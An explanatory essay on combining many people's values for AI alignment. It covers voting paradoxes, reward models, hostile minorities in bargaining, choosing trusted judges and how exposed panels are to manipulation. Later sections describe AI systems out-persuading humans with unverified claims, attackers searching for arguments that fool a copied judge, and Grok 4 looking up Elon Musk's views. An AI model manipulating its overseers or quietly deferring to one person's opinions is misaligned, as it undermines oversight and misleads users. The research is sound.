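Even a perfect copy of one doctor would apply her values to patients who don't share them. Pooling many people's judgments gives those patients a say, but it needs a rule for combining conflicting values into one answer, and that rule can produce an unreasonable result even when each person is reasonable.

### Majorities that contradict each other

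Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have to decide what an AI system should tell patients with a probable tension headache. Ana worries most about strokes. Ben worries about crowded emergency departments. Cara thinks that most headaches need no doctor, but that anyone who does need one should go straight to a hospital with a scanner.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
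| Ana | Hospital | Family doctor | Stay at home |
| Ben | Family doctor | Stay at home | Hospital |
| Cara | Stay at home | Hospital | Family doctor |

Ana and Cara prefer the hospital to the family doctor. Ana and Ben prefer the family doctor to staying at home. Ben and Cara prefer staying at home to the hospital. So every option loses to another by two votes to one. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the outcome depends on the order. For example, staying at home wins if the first vote is between the hospital and the family doctor, but the hospital wins if the first vote is between the family doctor and staying at home.

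Groups can also contradict themselves about reasons, a problem researchers call the judgment-aggregation paradox. Suppose three doctors agree to send a patient to hospital if and only if her headache is unlike any she has had before *and* a scan today could change her treatment.

| Doctor | New kind of headache? | Could a scan change treatment? | Send her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
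| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The patient goes to hospital if the doctors vote on the reasons, but stays at home if they vote on the conclusion. Developers face the same choice when they consult the public. They can pool people's views on principles, as a constitution does, or on particular answers, as ordinary ratings do. Each principle in a constitution could win a majority even if most people reject an answer that follows from those principles.

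### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It gives a result whatever rankings people submit.
- The result ranks all the options, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of some third option.

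Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's. Scaling up one doctor's judgment is a dictatorship in this sense. It meets the conditions because her ranking is consistent and nobody else's counts, so meeting them doesn't show that a rule is fair.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a simple majority works. Cycles would also disappear if everyone arranged the three options from least to most cautious and preferred whatever was closest to their own ideal. Cara doesn't fit this pattern because she prefers both extremes to the middle. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use how strongly people prefer each option, though such rules require a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

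Most voting rules give up the fourth condition instead. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters that fits the headache question well.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hospital | Family doctor | Stay at home |
| 4 | Hospital | Stay at home | Family doctor |
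| 9 | Family doctor | Stay at home | Hospital |
| 4 | Stay at home | Hospital | Family doctor |
| 2 | Stay at home | Family doctor | Hospital |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Staying at home wins with 25 points, ahead of the family doctor with 24 and the hospital with 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is staying at home, and the hospital then beats the family doctor by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest one, the hospital's 12 to 11 win over the family doctor, and picks the family doctor. Three respectable rules choose three different winners from the same votes, which gives a lot of power to whoever picks the rule.

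### When lying pays

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved another limit in the 1970s. If a rule picks a single winner from any set of rankings people might submit, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings. Two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the third person rates it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. With the median, the lie changes nothing, because the middle rating is 6 either way. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that people may have any preferences, whereas here everyone wants the final rating to be close to their own.

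The theorem shows that opportunities to lie exist, but not that they are common or easy to find. To gain by lying, people usually need to know roughly how others will vote. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. If the developers draw one ballot at random and follow it, nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a way to combine preferences without rewarding lies. It also describes a training method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that relies on medians and is approximately proof against lying. But random dictatorship has a serious weakness if some voters want to hurt others.

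### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Developers who train one reward model on many people's ratings are using a voting rule, whether or not they chose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training objective to a "hidden ballot box". Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly, and they sketch several ways to do it.

In one approach, several people rank the answers to each prompt, and the developers combine the rankings using a rule they choose before training the reward model. Another works much like jury learning, with a representative sample of the public as the jury. The most radical version doesn't train a reward model, and instead drafts many answers to each user's question and simulates a vote on them.

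The vote could pick three answers that together represent the public, rather than a single winner, and the system could show the patient all three. That suits a question about how much risk she is willing to take much better than one about whether her drugs are safe together. Groups that disagree deeply could also build separate AI systems, although Conitzer and colleagues worry that those systems might come into conflict. Their paper sets out an agenda and tests none of these designs.

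### Do the theorems make democratic alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023) is more pessimistic in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He applies Arrow's theorem to people who rank AI outputs and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a system while respecting democratic norms. Two companies could therefore use the same raters and get differently aligned systems, so he wants companies to publish their voting rules.

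The example of the 23 voters is a good argument for publishing the rule. But Arrow's theorem doesn't stop developers from treating every rater equally, as the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all do. Mishra's example of two competing rules is also wrong. In it, 30% of raters rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. He says output 1 wins under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, and output 2 wins under majority rule. In fact output 2 has the most first choices, and no output wins under majority rule, because majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

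His stronger claim uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose at least two people should each have the final say over a private matter of their own. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee them that say for every possible set of preferences and also never choose an option when everybody prefers another.

For example, suppose an AI system can deliver bad news bluntly or gently. Dora finds bluntness upsetting, but thinks it would be even worse for Eli. She would most like neither of them to get it, then only herself, then only Eli. Eli likes bluntness, but thinks Dora needs it more. He would most like only Dora to get it, then only himself, then neither. If they each control their own settings, Dora chooses gentle and Eli chooses blunt, so only Eli gets blunt news, even though both would have preferred that only Dora did.

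Mishra's example about how a system should describe a political party doesn't contain this conflict. One of its three outputs respects both people's private choices, and the two never agree that another output is better. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't support his conclusion that developers should build systems for narrower groups, since the problem can arise with only two people.

The conflict arises because Dora and Eli have preferences about each other's settings. Developers can let users control their own settings and ignore what others want those settings to be. This is possible, though it requires a value judgment and leaves Dora and Eli with a result they both like less than another.

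### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that ordinary reward models rank answers by Borda count, a rule well known to social choice theorists. An answer's Borda count here is how often raters prefer it, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score.

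At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins (ignoring a small technical correction):

Σ_c P_model(A beats c) = Σ_c P_actual(A beats c)

Raising an answer's score raises all of its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins has to get a higher score.

In their example, three groups of raters get different amounts of benefit from three answers.

| Share of raters | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
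|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Answer A has by far the highest average, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time and A 40% of the time, so B wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. The reward model therefore ranks B first because B beats C so often, even though C is few raters' first choice.

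Near-duplicates can have a similar effect, and chatbots produce many of them. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer "see your family doctor" to "go to hospital", and the other 40 prefer the reverse. The developers then add a slightly clumsier version of the hospital advice, which everyone ranks just below the original. The family doctor advice gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, and the original hospital advice gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. The hospital advice now wins, although no rater has changed their preference between the two original answers.

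Combining people's preferences can hide serious harm to a minority, even when there are only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI adviser for students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose leaving it out benefits 80 students by 1 point each and harms the other 20 by 20 points each. The total effect is 80 − 400 = −320, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the model learns to do that.

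Better analysis of the same comparisons can't always fix this. Suppose half of raters prefer answer B to answer A, and A is worth 0 to everybody. If B is worth 3 to its supporters and −1 to its opponents, its average is 1 and the system should choose B. If B is worth 1 to its supporters and −3 to its opponents, its average is −1 and the system should choose A. The raters' choices are split 50–50 in both cases, so no algorithm given only those choices can distinguish them. But when the variation between ratings is random and similar for every answer, the Borda count ranks answers by their average benefit, so it handles occasion errors much better than real conflicts of values.

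Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested this on comparisons in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded avoiding harm, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a model that judged answers by the bottom of their predicted range. The second model was less accurate at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts (66.2% compared with 68.2%). Using the bottom of the range makes the system cautious where people disagree, which is useful for dangerous requests but might also suppress information that a minority badly needs.

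### How much comparisons can reveal

More recent work has measured how much benefit can get lost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more sharply choices respond to differences in value. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

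(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the guarantee can't be better than about 40% of the possible benefit.

Suppose that about 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the other 80% get 0.1 from every answer except A. Given a choice between A and any other answer, the minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so A ties 50–50. But A's average benefit is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. The tie doesn't reflect this difference because the minority can't choose A more than 100% of the time, however much it matters to them.

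Standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually restrict how far training may move a model from its original behaviour, and under that restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. For Ana, Ben and Cara, that means giving each piece of advice to a random third of patients. Patients with identical symptoms might reasonably object to getting different advice. These results describe worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't show how often real ratings come close to them.

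According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Liu and colleagues proved that under fairly general assumptions, a large enough dataset of answers is almost certain to contain a cycle. A cycle is a serious problem only if it involves the best answers, since one among bad answers does little harm when a good answer beats them all. The same paper cites a more reassuring proof that RLHF respects majorities when one evaluator labels each pair, though each "majority" is then a single person.

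Another proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the system to serve whichever group is worst off. But comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's scores. Adding five points to all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off, while changing none of the choices people make. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that weighted sums of people's scores are essentially the only combinations that always avoid this ambiguity.

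*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size, so that a 60–40 split doesn't lead to the same advice for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says several newer methods make the voting rule more explicit, but doesn't describe all of their links to social choice theory as settled practice.

### A small minority that wants to do harm

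Measuring how strongly people feel helps a minority that faces serious harm, but it can also help a minority that wants to cause it. One method rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance and then adds them up. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes and Bob cares about only one. After rescaling, that outcome is worth about 1,000 points more to him than any other. People who like half of the outcomes and dislike the other half have a gap of only 2 points, so Bob can outvote 499 of them.

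A majority vote has the opposite weakness. If 51% of people would mildly enjoy seeing an all-powerful AI system hurt the other 49%, any rule that always follows the majority would have the system hurt them. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI system act on what everyone would want after ideal reflection. To prevent the majority from harming the minority, some versions have people's representatives bargain as if a randomly chosen representative would become dictator should the talks fail, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

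Thomas Cederborg, a critic of such proposals, noticed what this does when a few people truly want to do harm. Suppose they make up 1% of the population. For everyone else, the best outcome is worth 1, having nothing is worth 0, and the outcome the 1% want is worth −100. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

Having nothing is better than that, so the 1% can demand nearly everything in return for not carrying out their plan. The worse the harm they want, the more they can demand:

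| Harm to everyone else | What everyone else can expect if talks fail |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

In the last row, the other 99% would accept even an outcome worth −9, which is far worse than nothing. The 1% don't have to bluff, because they want the harm for its own sake.

Yudkowsky conceded in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023 that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to build the system. In his view, people with ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try.

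The obvious fix is to change the starting point so that if the talks fail, there is no superintelligent AI and life goes on as before. The system may act only in ways that leave nobody worse off than that, so the 1% can no longer threaten anyone with a dictator.

But people can still gain from being hostile. Suppose ten people have to share 20 cakes, and one of them, the fanatic, loses a point for every cake that anybody else gets. A fair split gives each person two cakes, which leaves the fanatic with 2 − 18 = −16 points, so the fanatic vetoes it. The fanatic accepts 11 cakes if the others get one each, because 11 − 9 = 2. This is unfair to the other nine, but far better for them than what they risked under the random dictator.

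There may also be no acceptable action. If one person thinks that an AI system that fails to punish sinners is worse than no AI system, and one of the supposed sinners refuses to be punished, every plan leaves somebody worse off than having no system. Critics of this objection doubt that such views would survive ideal reflection, but two people with conflicting views, out of eight billion, would be enough to rule out every plan. The system would then do nothing, which at least avoids making anyone worse off.

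Cederborg prefers to restrict which preferences count. The system would ignore a preference about Steve unless it reflects concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve approves of counting it. This removes the threat directly, much like ignoring Dora's and Eli's wishes about each other's settings. Yudkowsky's contributor check had a similar aim, but it depended on the contributors to notice the harm.

### Is the problem inherent in serving a group?

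Cederborg draws a much broader conclusion, that any AI system that does what a group wants is dangerous for the individuals in it. One person among billions has practically no influence over the system's goals concerning them, and a clever enough system could find a way to achieve those goals.

Cederborg gives the example of a man called Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else would prefer Dave to be someone who doesn't, and nobody has any view about personal freedom. A system that does what the group wants would alter Dave, but one that gives people control over how it treats them would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no system can do both.

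The conclusion follows if "what the group wants" means every preference anyone has about anybody else. But the example depends on nobody in it caring about personal freedom. Real people often do, and they can agree to protect one another's private choices before they vote on anything else. Cederborg's fix still takes its goals from everybody and only limits which preferences count. So his argument is strong against pooling without individual rights, but much weaker against pooling in general.

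By the same standard, scaling up one person looks worse. Dave has no say over what a copied doctor wants for him either, unless he is that doctor. The safety of relying on one person also depends heavily on how that person is selected. If the developers picked someone at random from Cederborg's population, everyone else's expectation would again be about −0.01. If careful selection reduced the chance of picking a hostile person from 1% to 0.1%, that expectation would rise to 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9.

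Cederborg's argument that a group has no natural starting point is stronger. The doctor can object if a system misrepresents her wishes, but a divided population can't object as a group until somebody has chosen a rule for settling its disagreements. People also disagree about that rule.

### One person can be divided too

A single person's preferences can conflict too. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Behavioural economists have produced such cycles in experiments by choosing items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. In the headache case, the doctor might prefer the hospital to the family doctor because she thinks about strokes, the family doctor to staying at home because she thinks about other illnesses, and staying at home to the hospital because she thinks about the crowded waiting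 room.

In her own clinic, she might notice that her comparisons went in a circle. But in a tree of copies, each copy may see only one comparison, so the final advice could depend on the order in which the top copy asked its questions, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cara.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that the "voters" in social choice theory can be principles instead of people. Suppose the doctor has three principles, and they rank the headache options exactly as Ana, Ben and Cara did. If she knows only how each principle ranks the options, Arrow's theorem applies to her as well. The conflict in the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues was between two standards of judgment, so a single rater who thinks about helpfulness in the morning and safety in the afternoon could also produce the Borda result.

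She still has advantages over a group. She can often tell which of her principles matters more in a particular case, but nobody has a reliable way to compare Ana's fear of strokes with Ben's dislike of crowded hospitals. She also rarely holds one principle for the purpose of undermining another, so she has no close equivalent of the hostile 1%.

Arbital suggests several ways to help the person with the circular tastes. The cook could offer all three toppings at once and see which they pick, work out which they would enjoy most, or explain the cycle and ask what they want done about it. Developers could likewise show the doctor all three pieces of advice together, or explain the cycle to her. If her answer depends on how they explain it, they will have to decide which explanation to use.

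To correct the doctor's inconsistencies, developers need a theory of what she really values. Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers could use this theory to remove judgments they find inconvenient. The system would then partly reflect the developers' values, although it officially copies only the doctor.

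## Who is trusted, and who can influence them?

The developers choose the doctor and interpret the doctor's values. Someone also has to choose the members of a panel, unless it includes everyone. Once the doctor or panel members have been given this role, other people have a reason to bribe, threaten or persuade them. The doctor or panel members also settle questions for patients who never agreed to give them that power.

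### Can developers spot a good judge in advance?

At the start of 2006, The Wall Street Journal named the economist Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 forecasters over the previous six months. A company that then relied on him alone would have been disappointed, because his next forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recommend ranking judges by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top three to six, as a compromise between following one expert and averaging everybody. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy. The small groups almost always beat the top-ranked individual and generally did at least as well as the whole panel. The published paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), used 90 data sets and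 found that groups of five knowledgeable judges were very accurate in a wide range of settings.

In one of their examples, five people forecast the attendance at a series of films. The best forecaster is off by an average of 10 people, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. Of 96 adults asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 answered 30. That is too pessimistic, because some forecasts will be too high when others are too low. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on the truth, the average of the best three is off by √(10² + 20² + 30²)/3, or about 12.5.

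| Who makes the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The best forecaster | 10 |
| One of the best three, picked at random | 20 |
| The best three, averaged | 12.5 |
| One of the five, picked at random | 30 |
| All five, averaged | 14.8 |

Relying on one person works best here if the developers know exactly who the best forecaster is. If they can only narrow it down to three people, they should average those people's forecasts. Mannes and colleagues suspect the second situation is the usual one. People can often pick out the better members of a group but not the best one, and they easily mistake confidence or talkativeness for knowledge.

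Other researchers have also found that past results help in choosing whom to trust. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) studied millions of choices by participants in fantasy football, who pick real players and score points when those players do well. Small groups that the researchers could identify in advance beat the larger crowd. Many participants would also have done better by copying one person with a good record, which gives some support to scaling up a single judge. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that prediction markets and polls are equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and advises managers to use small, select crowds.

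All of these people answered many questions and found out fairly soon whether they were right. Telling good judges apart takes many questions. If one doctor is right 80% of the time and another 70%, a 20-question test puts the better doctor ahead only about 71% of the time. With 100 questions, that rises to about 94%. A cardiologist might collect a hundred confirmed diagnoses within months, but someone who predicts whether an AI system will still be safe in twenty years learns the outcome perhaps twice in a career.

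Moral questions have no answer key. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers having an AI system learn good conduct by imitating a moral expert, provided that such a person exists and developers can reliably identify them. To grade the candidates, developers would already need to know the right moral answers, and then they would hardly need the expert. They can still test for related qualities, such as whether a candidate knows the relevant facts, gives the same verdict twice, and changes their mind when someone points out a mistake, but a cruel person could pass all of these tests.

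### Should a wise minority decide for everyone?

In 2011 a writer on an online forum argued that developers should start with the wishes of a small, distinguished group, such as the living winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize, instead of extrapolating everyone's wishes, as coherent extrapolated volition does.

Part of the argument was practical. The system might need a detailed recording of each person's brain, and making seven billion of them could be impossible even if everybody agreed. If the developers disrupted the whole world to collect the recordings and the first attempt failed, people might not allow another. Any delay would also give less careful developers more time to finish first.

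The writer also expected a better result, because a group with similar values would have fewer conflicts for the system to resolve. Yudkowsky himself saw a real possibility that humanity's extrapolated majority wouldn't turn out to be kind, so it might be safer to start with people who had devoted their lives to science. The writer thought the unfairness of excluding everyone else mattered very little compared with what was at stake, and the chosen group could still include the rest of humanity later.

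The writer did not want to extrapolate just one person, who might turn out to be hostile to everybody else. A larger group reduces that risk. But the writer admitted that a small group could fall under the influence of one member or one ideology.

Critics replied that Nobel Prizes reward scientific work, not good character. Extrapolation already makes everyone better informed and faster at thinking, so intelligence may be the quality least worth selecting for. People with similar backgrounds and unusually large egos could also all go wrong in the same way.

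If the developers chose 1,000 people by lottery, they would need 1,000 recordings instead of billions, and nobody would have to decide who is wise. A value that 10% of humanity holds would nearly always turn up in about 8% to 12% of this random sample.

Anyone can also make the proposal's argument for their own favourites. One critic compared this to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If every project extrapolates its own preferred group, each has more reason to race the others. Another participant asked why the developers shouldn't extrapolate themselves, since by definition nothing would suit them better. It is hard to see what would stop them if fairness counts for almost nothing.

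### Would different people reach the same values on reflection?

The choice of person would matter much less if nearly everyone arrived at the same values after enough thought. A doctor, a Nobel Prize winner and a random member of the public would then all lead the system to roughly the same values. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) calls this kind of convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

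Carlsmith starts from a standard argument that a very powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal may create a future with almost nothing of value in it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal leaves out people's dislike of boredom, so it gives them a single perfect experience over and over. He also imagines one that leaves out their wish for contact with reality and puts them in machines that simulate a wonderful life. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such futures. If they still felt that way after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips.

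People with different values can agree about ordinary cases and still want opposite things in extreme ones. One kind of utilitarian wants to maximize happiness, while another wants to minimize suffering. Both would treat a patient's pain, but if they controlled the universe, the first would fill it with happiness and the second might prefer it empty. A doctor's record in her clinic may therefore reveal little about what she'd do with far greater power.

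Many people also care mostly about themselves, their families and their communities, so they want good things for different people. Reflection might make them more generous, but Carlsmith thinks this needs to be shown rather than assumed.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self, since even reading a book tomorrow might change your values. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks many people would do far better with enormous power than a paperclip-maximizing AI would, and he suspects the real problem is giving anyone that much power. People with different values can live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from becoming dictator. But spreading power isn't enough, because the people or systems that share it also need some decent values.

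Two commenters on Carlsmith's essay gave reasons to be less worried. In one's example, everybody wants tasty food for themselves and nobody cares if others starve, but they can still all agree to build an AI system that feeds everyone. People don't need their values to be in control as long as the system includes them, which favours pooling. The other commenter noted that what one person wants can include other people getting what *they* want. Someone with that wish could safely decide for others if the wish survives reflection and the developers pick the right person.

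A third commenter didn't trust even their present self with unlimited power, and saw no way to make moral progress except by arguing with equals. If that is right, scaling up one person's judgment removes the arguments with equals that help make it trustworthy. Copies of the person can argue with one another, but they all start from the same opinions.

### What a panel protects against

A good person can also go wrong because someone gets at them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given judge has taken a bribe, given in to a threat or fallen for a trick, and that this happens to each judge independently. A system that relies on one judge then fails 5% of the time. A majority vote of nine fails only if at least five are compromised:

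Σ C(9, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(9 − j), adding up the terms from j = 5 to j = 9

This comes to about 0.003%, or one chance in 30,000. The panel is about 1,500 times safer than the single judge.

If there is also a 2% chance that someone finds an argument that persuades everybody, the single judge fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The panel fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00003, or just over 2%.

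| Chance of an argument that works on everyone | One judge fails | Panel of nine fails | How many times safer the panel is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.003% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.10% | 49 |
| 2% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 1.4 |

The panel is safer in every row, but most of its advantage is gone by the third row. Adding more judges would barely help, because the failure rate can't fall below the chance of the shared argument.

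These figures also hold only if the attacker has to win over five people. If the panel would otherwise split five to four, the attacker needs to change only one vote, so a panel is easiest to manipulate on the questions that divide it most.

Copying also lets an attacker who gets hold of the doctor's model test arguments on it. If each new argument has a one in a thousand chance of fooling her, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one that works, and that argument will work on every copy. Training an AI system on her approval performs a similar search, even if nobody intends it. A simulated jury has the same weakness, but an attacker has to find arguments that fool most of the jurors at once.

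### How persuasive are AI systems?

Nobody knows how likely it is that one argument could persuade everyone, but AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or less.

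The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The most worrying result for a panel is that this held in almost every group of participants. The researchers divided participants in 14 ways, including by demographic group, politics and psychology, and the AI systems were significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups. Knowledge of the topic reduced the AI systems' lead only from 7.0 points to 5.4. Choosing a more varied panel may therefore give little protection against AI persuasion.

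A majority vote protects a panel well against persuaders who usually fail, but hardly at all against one who succeeds about half the time. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. If nine panel members all opposed a proposal, talked to the persuader separately, and responded independently at these rates, the human persuaders would win a majority between 4% and 16% of the time, and the AI system 45% of the time.

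The persuaders' success didn't depend much on whether their claims were true. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Discussion may not help a panel much if every member has heard the same false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When they limited an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This gives developers a reason to keep messages to judges short, although even the coached debaters moved people by nearly ten points.

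Waiting also reduces the AI systems' effect, which had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. A panel could vote again after a delay when a decision isn't urgent, but the patient asking about ibuprofen can't wait months for an answer.

The experiments tested one-sided persuasion about British politics, not attempts to mislead people who oversee AI. In a debate, a second AI system could expose false claims, which might make the judge much harder to fool. On the other hand, the AI systems in the experiments were not trained on the responses of the particular people they tried to persuade, whereas a system that learns from its judges' approval would be.

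### When Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI systems could gain a lot of influence by choosing which positions those systems argue for. One person's opinions can also enter a widely used system without anyone clearly deciding to include them.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a new version of its chatbot. According to the Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*, it sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. Simon Willison, who was testing the model, saw this happen when he asked about the conflict in the Middle East without mentioning Musk. Grok's visible reasoning included the claim that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

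Another user asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok looked at the polls and then searched Musk's posts, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. It found nothing from him about the election, but noted that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions.

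xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions.

If xAI's account is right, Grok inferred that it was supposed to share Musk's opinions, without anyone appointing him as the trusted person. A system trained on thousands of people's ratings could make the same kind of inference on a question the ratings don't cover, and one person would then influence the answers given to every user. People noticed Grok doing this because it showed its searches. They might not have noticed if the model had already learned Musk's opinions in training and didn't need to search for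 them.

A model's sources can also affect its answers. In a study of nearly 500 US elections by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, Grok recommended the Republican candidate 92% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Grok relied partly on conservative sources, and that without web access it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. This suggests that someone could influence an AI judge by changing what it reads, without changing its training, though it doesn't show that Musk's opinions caused the pattern.

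### Do people have a right to a say?

A judge may have no right to decide for others, even if nobody can bribe or fool them. If the doctor's tolerance for risk determines the advice every headache patient gets, a patient who disagrees can reasonably ask why the doctor's tolerance should count.

If developers knew which moral rules were correct, they could justify an AI system by showing that it follows them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that moral uncertainty prevents this. Reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter and how much, whether moral questions have a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. The moral justification for whatever rules the developers choose is therefore incomplete. Public participation is meant to add a political justification, because the people who live under the rules had a say in them even if nobody can prove the rules are right.

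The jury theorem doesn't fill this gap, because experts can take majority votes too, and because it assumes that a correct answer exists, which is one of the things people doubt. Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. People who set an AI system's rules can limit what its users do, for example by making a shopping assistant refuse to buy meat. Defenders of public participation say that this is coercion and needs a justification, which a public process can provide and experts can't. Steingrüber and Baum question each of these claims.

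An assistant that won't buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, any more than a vegan supermarket does. This changes if the assistant becomes the standard way to shop and people have no practical alternative.

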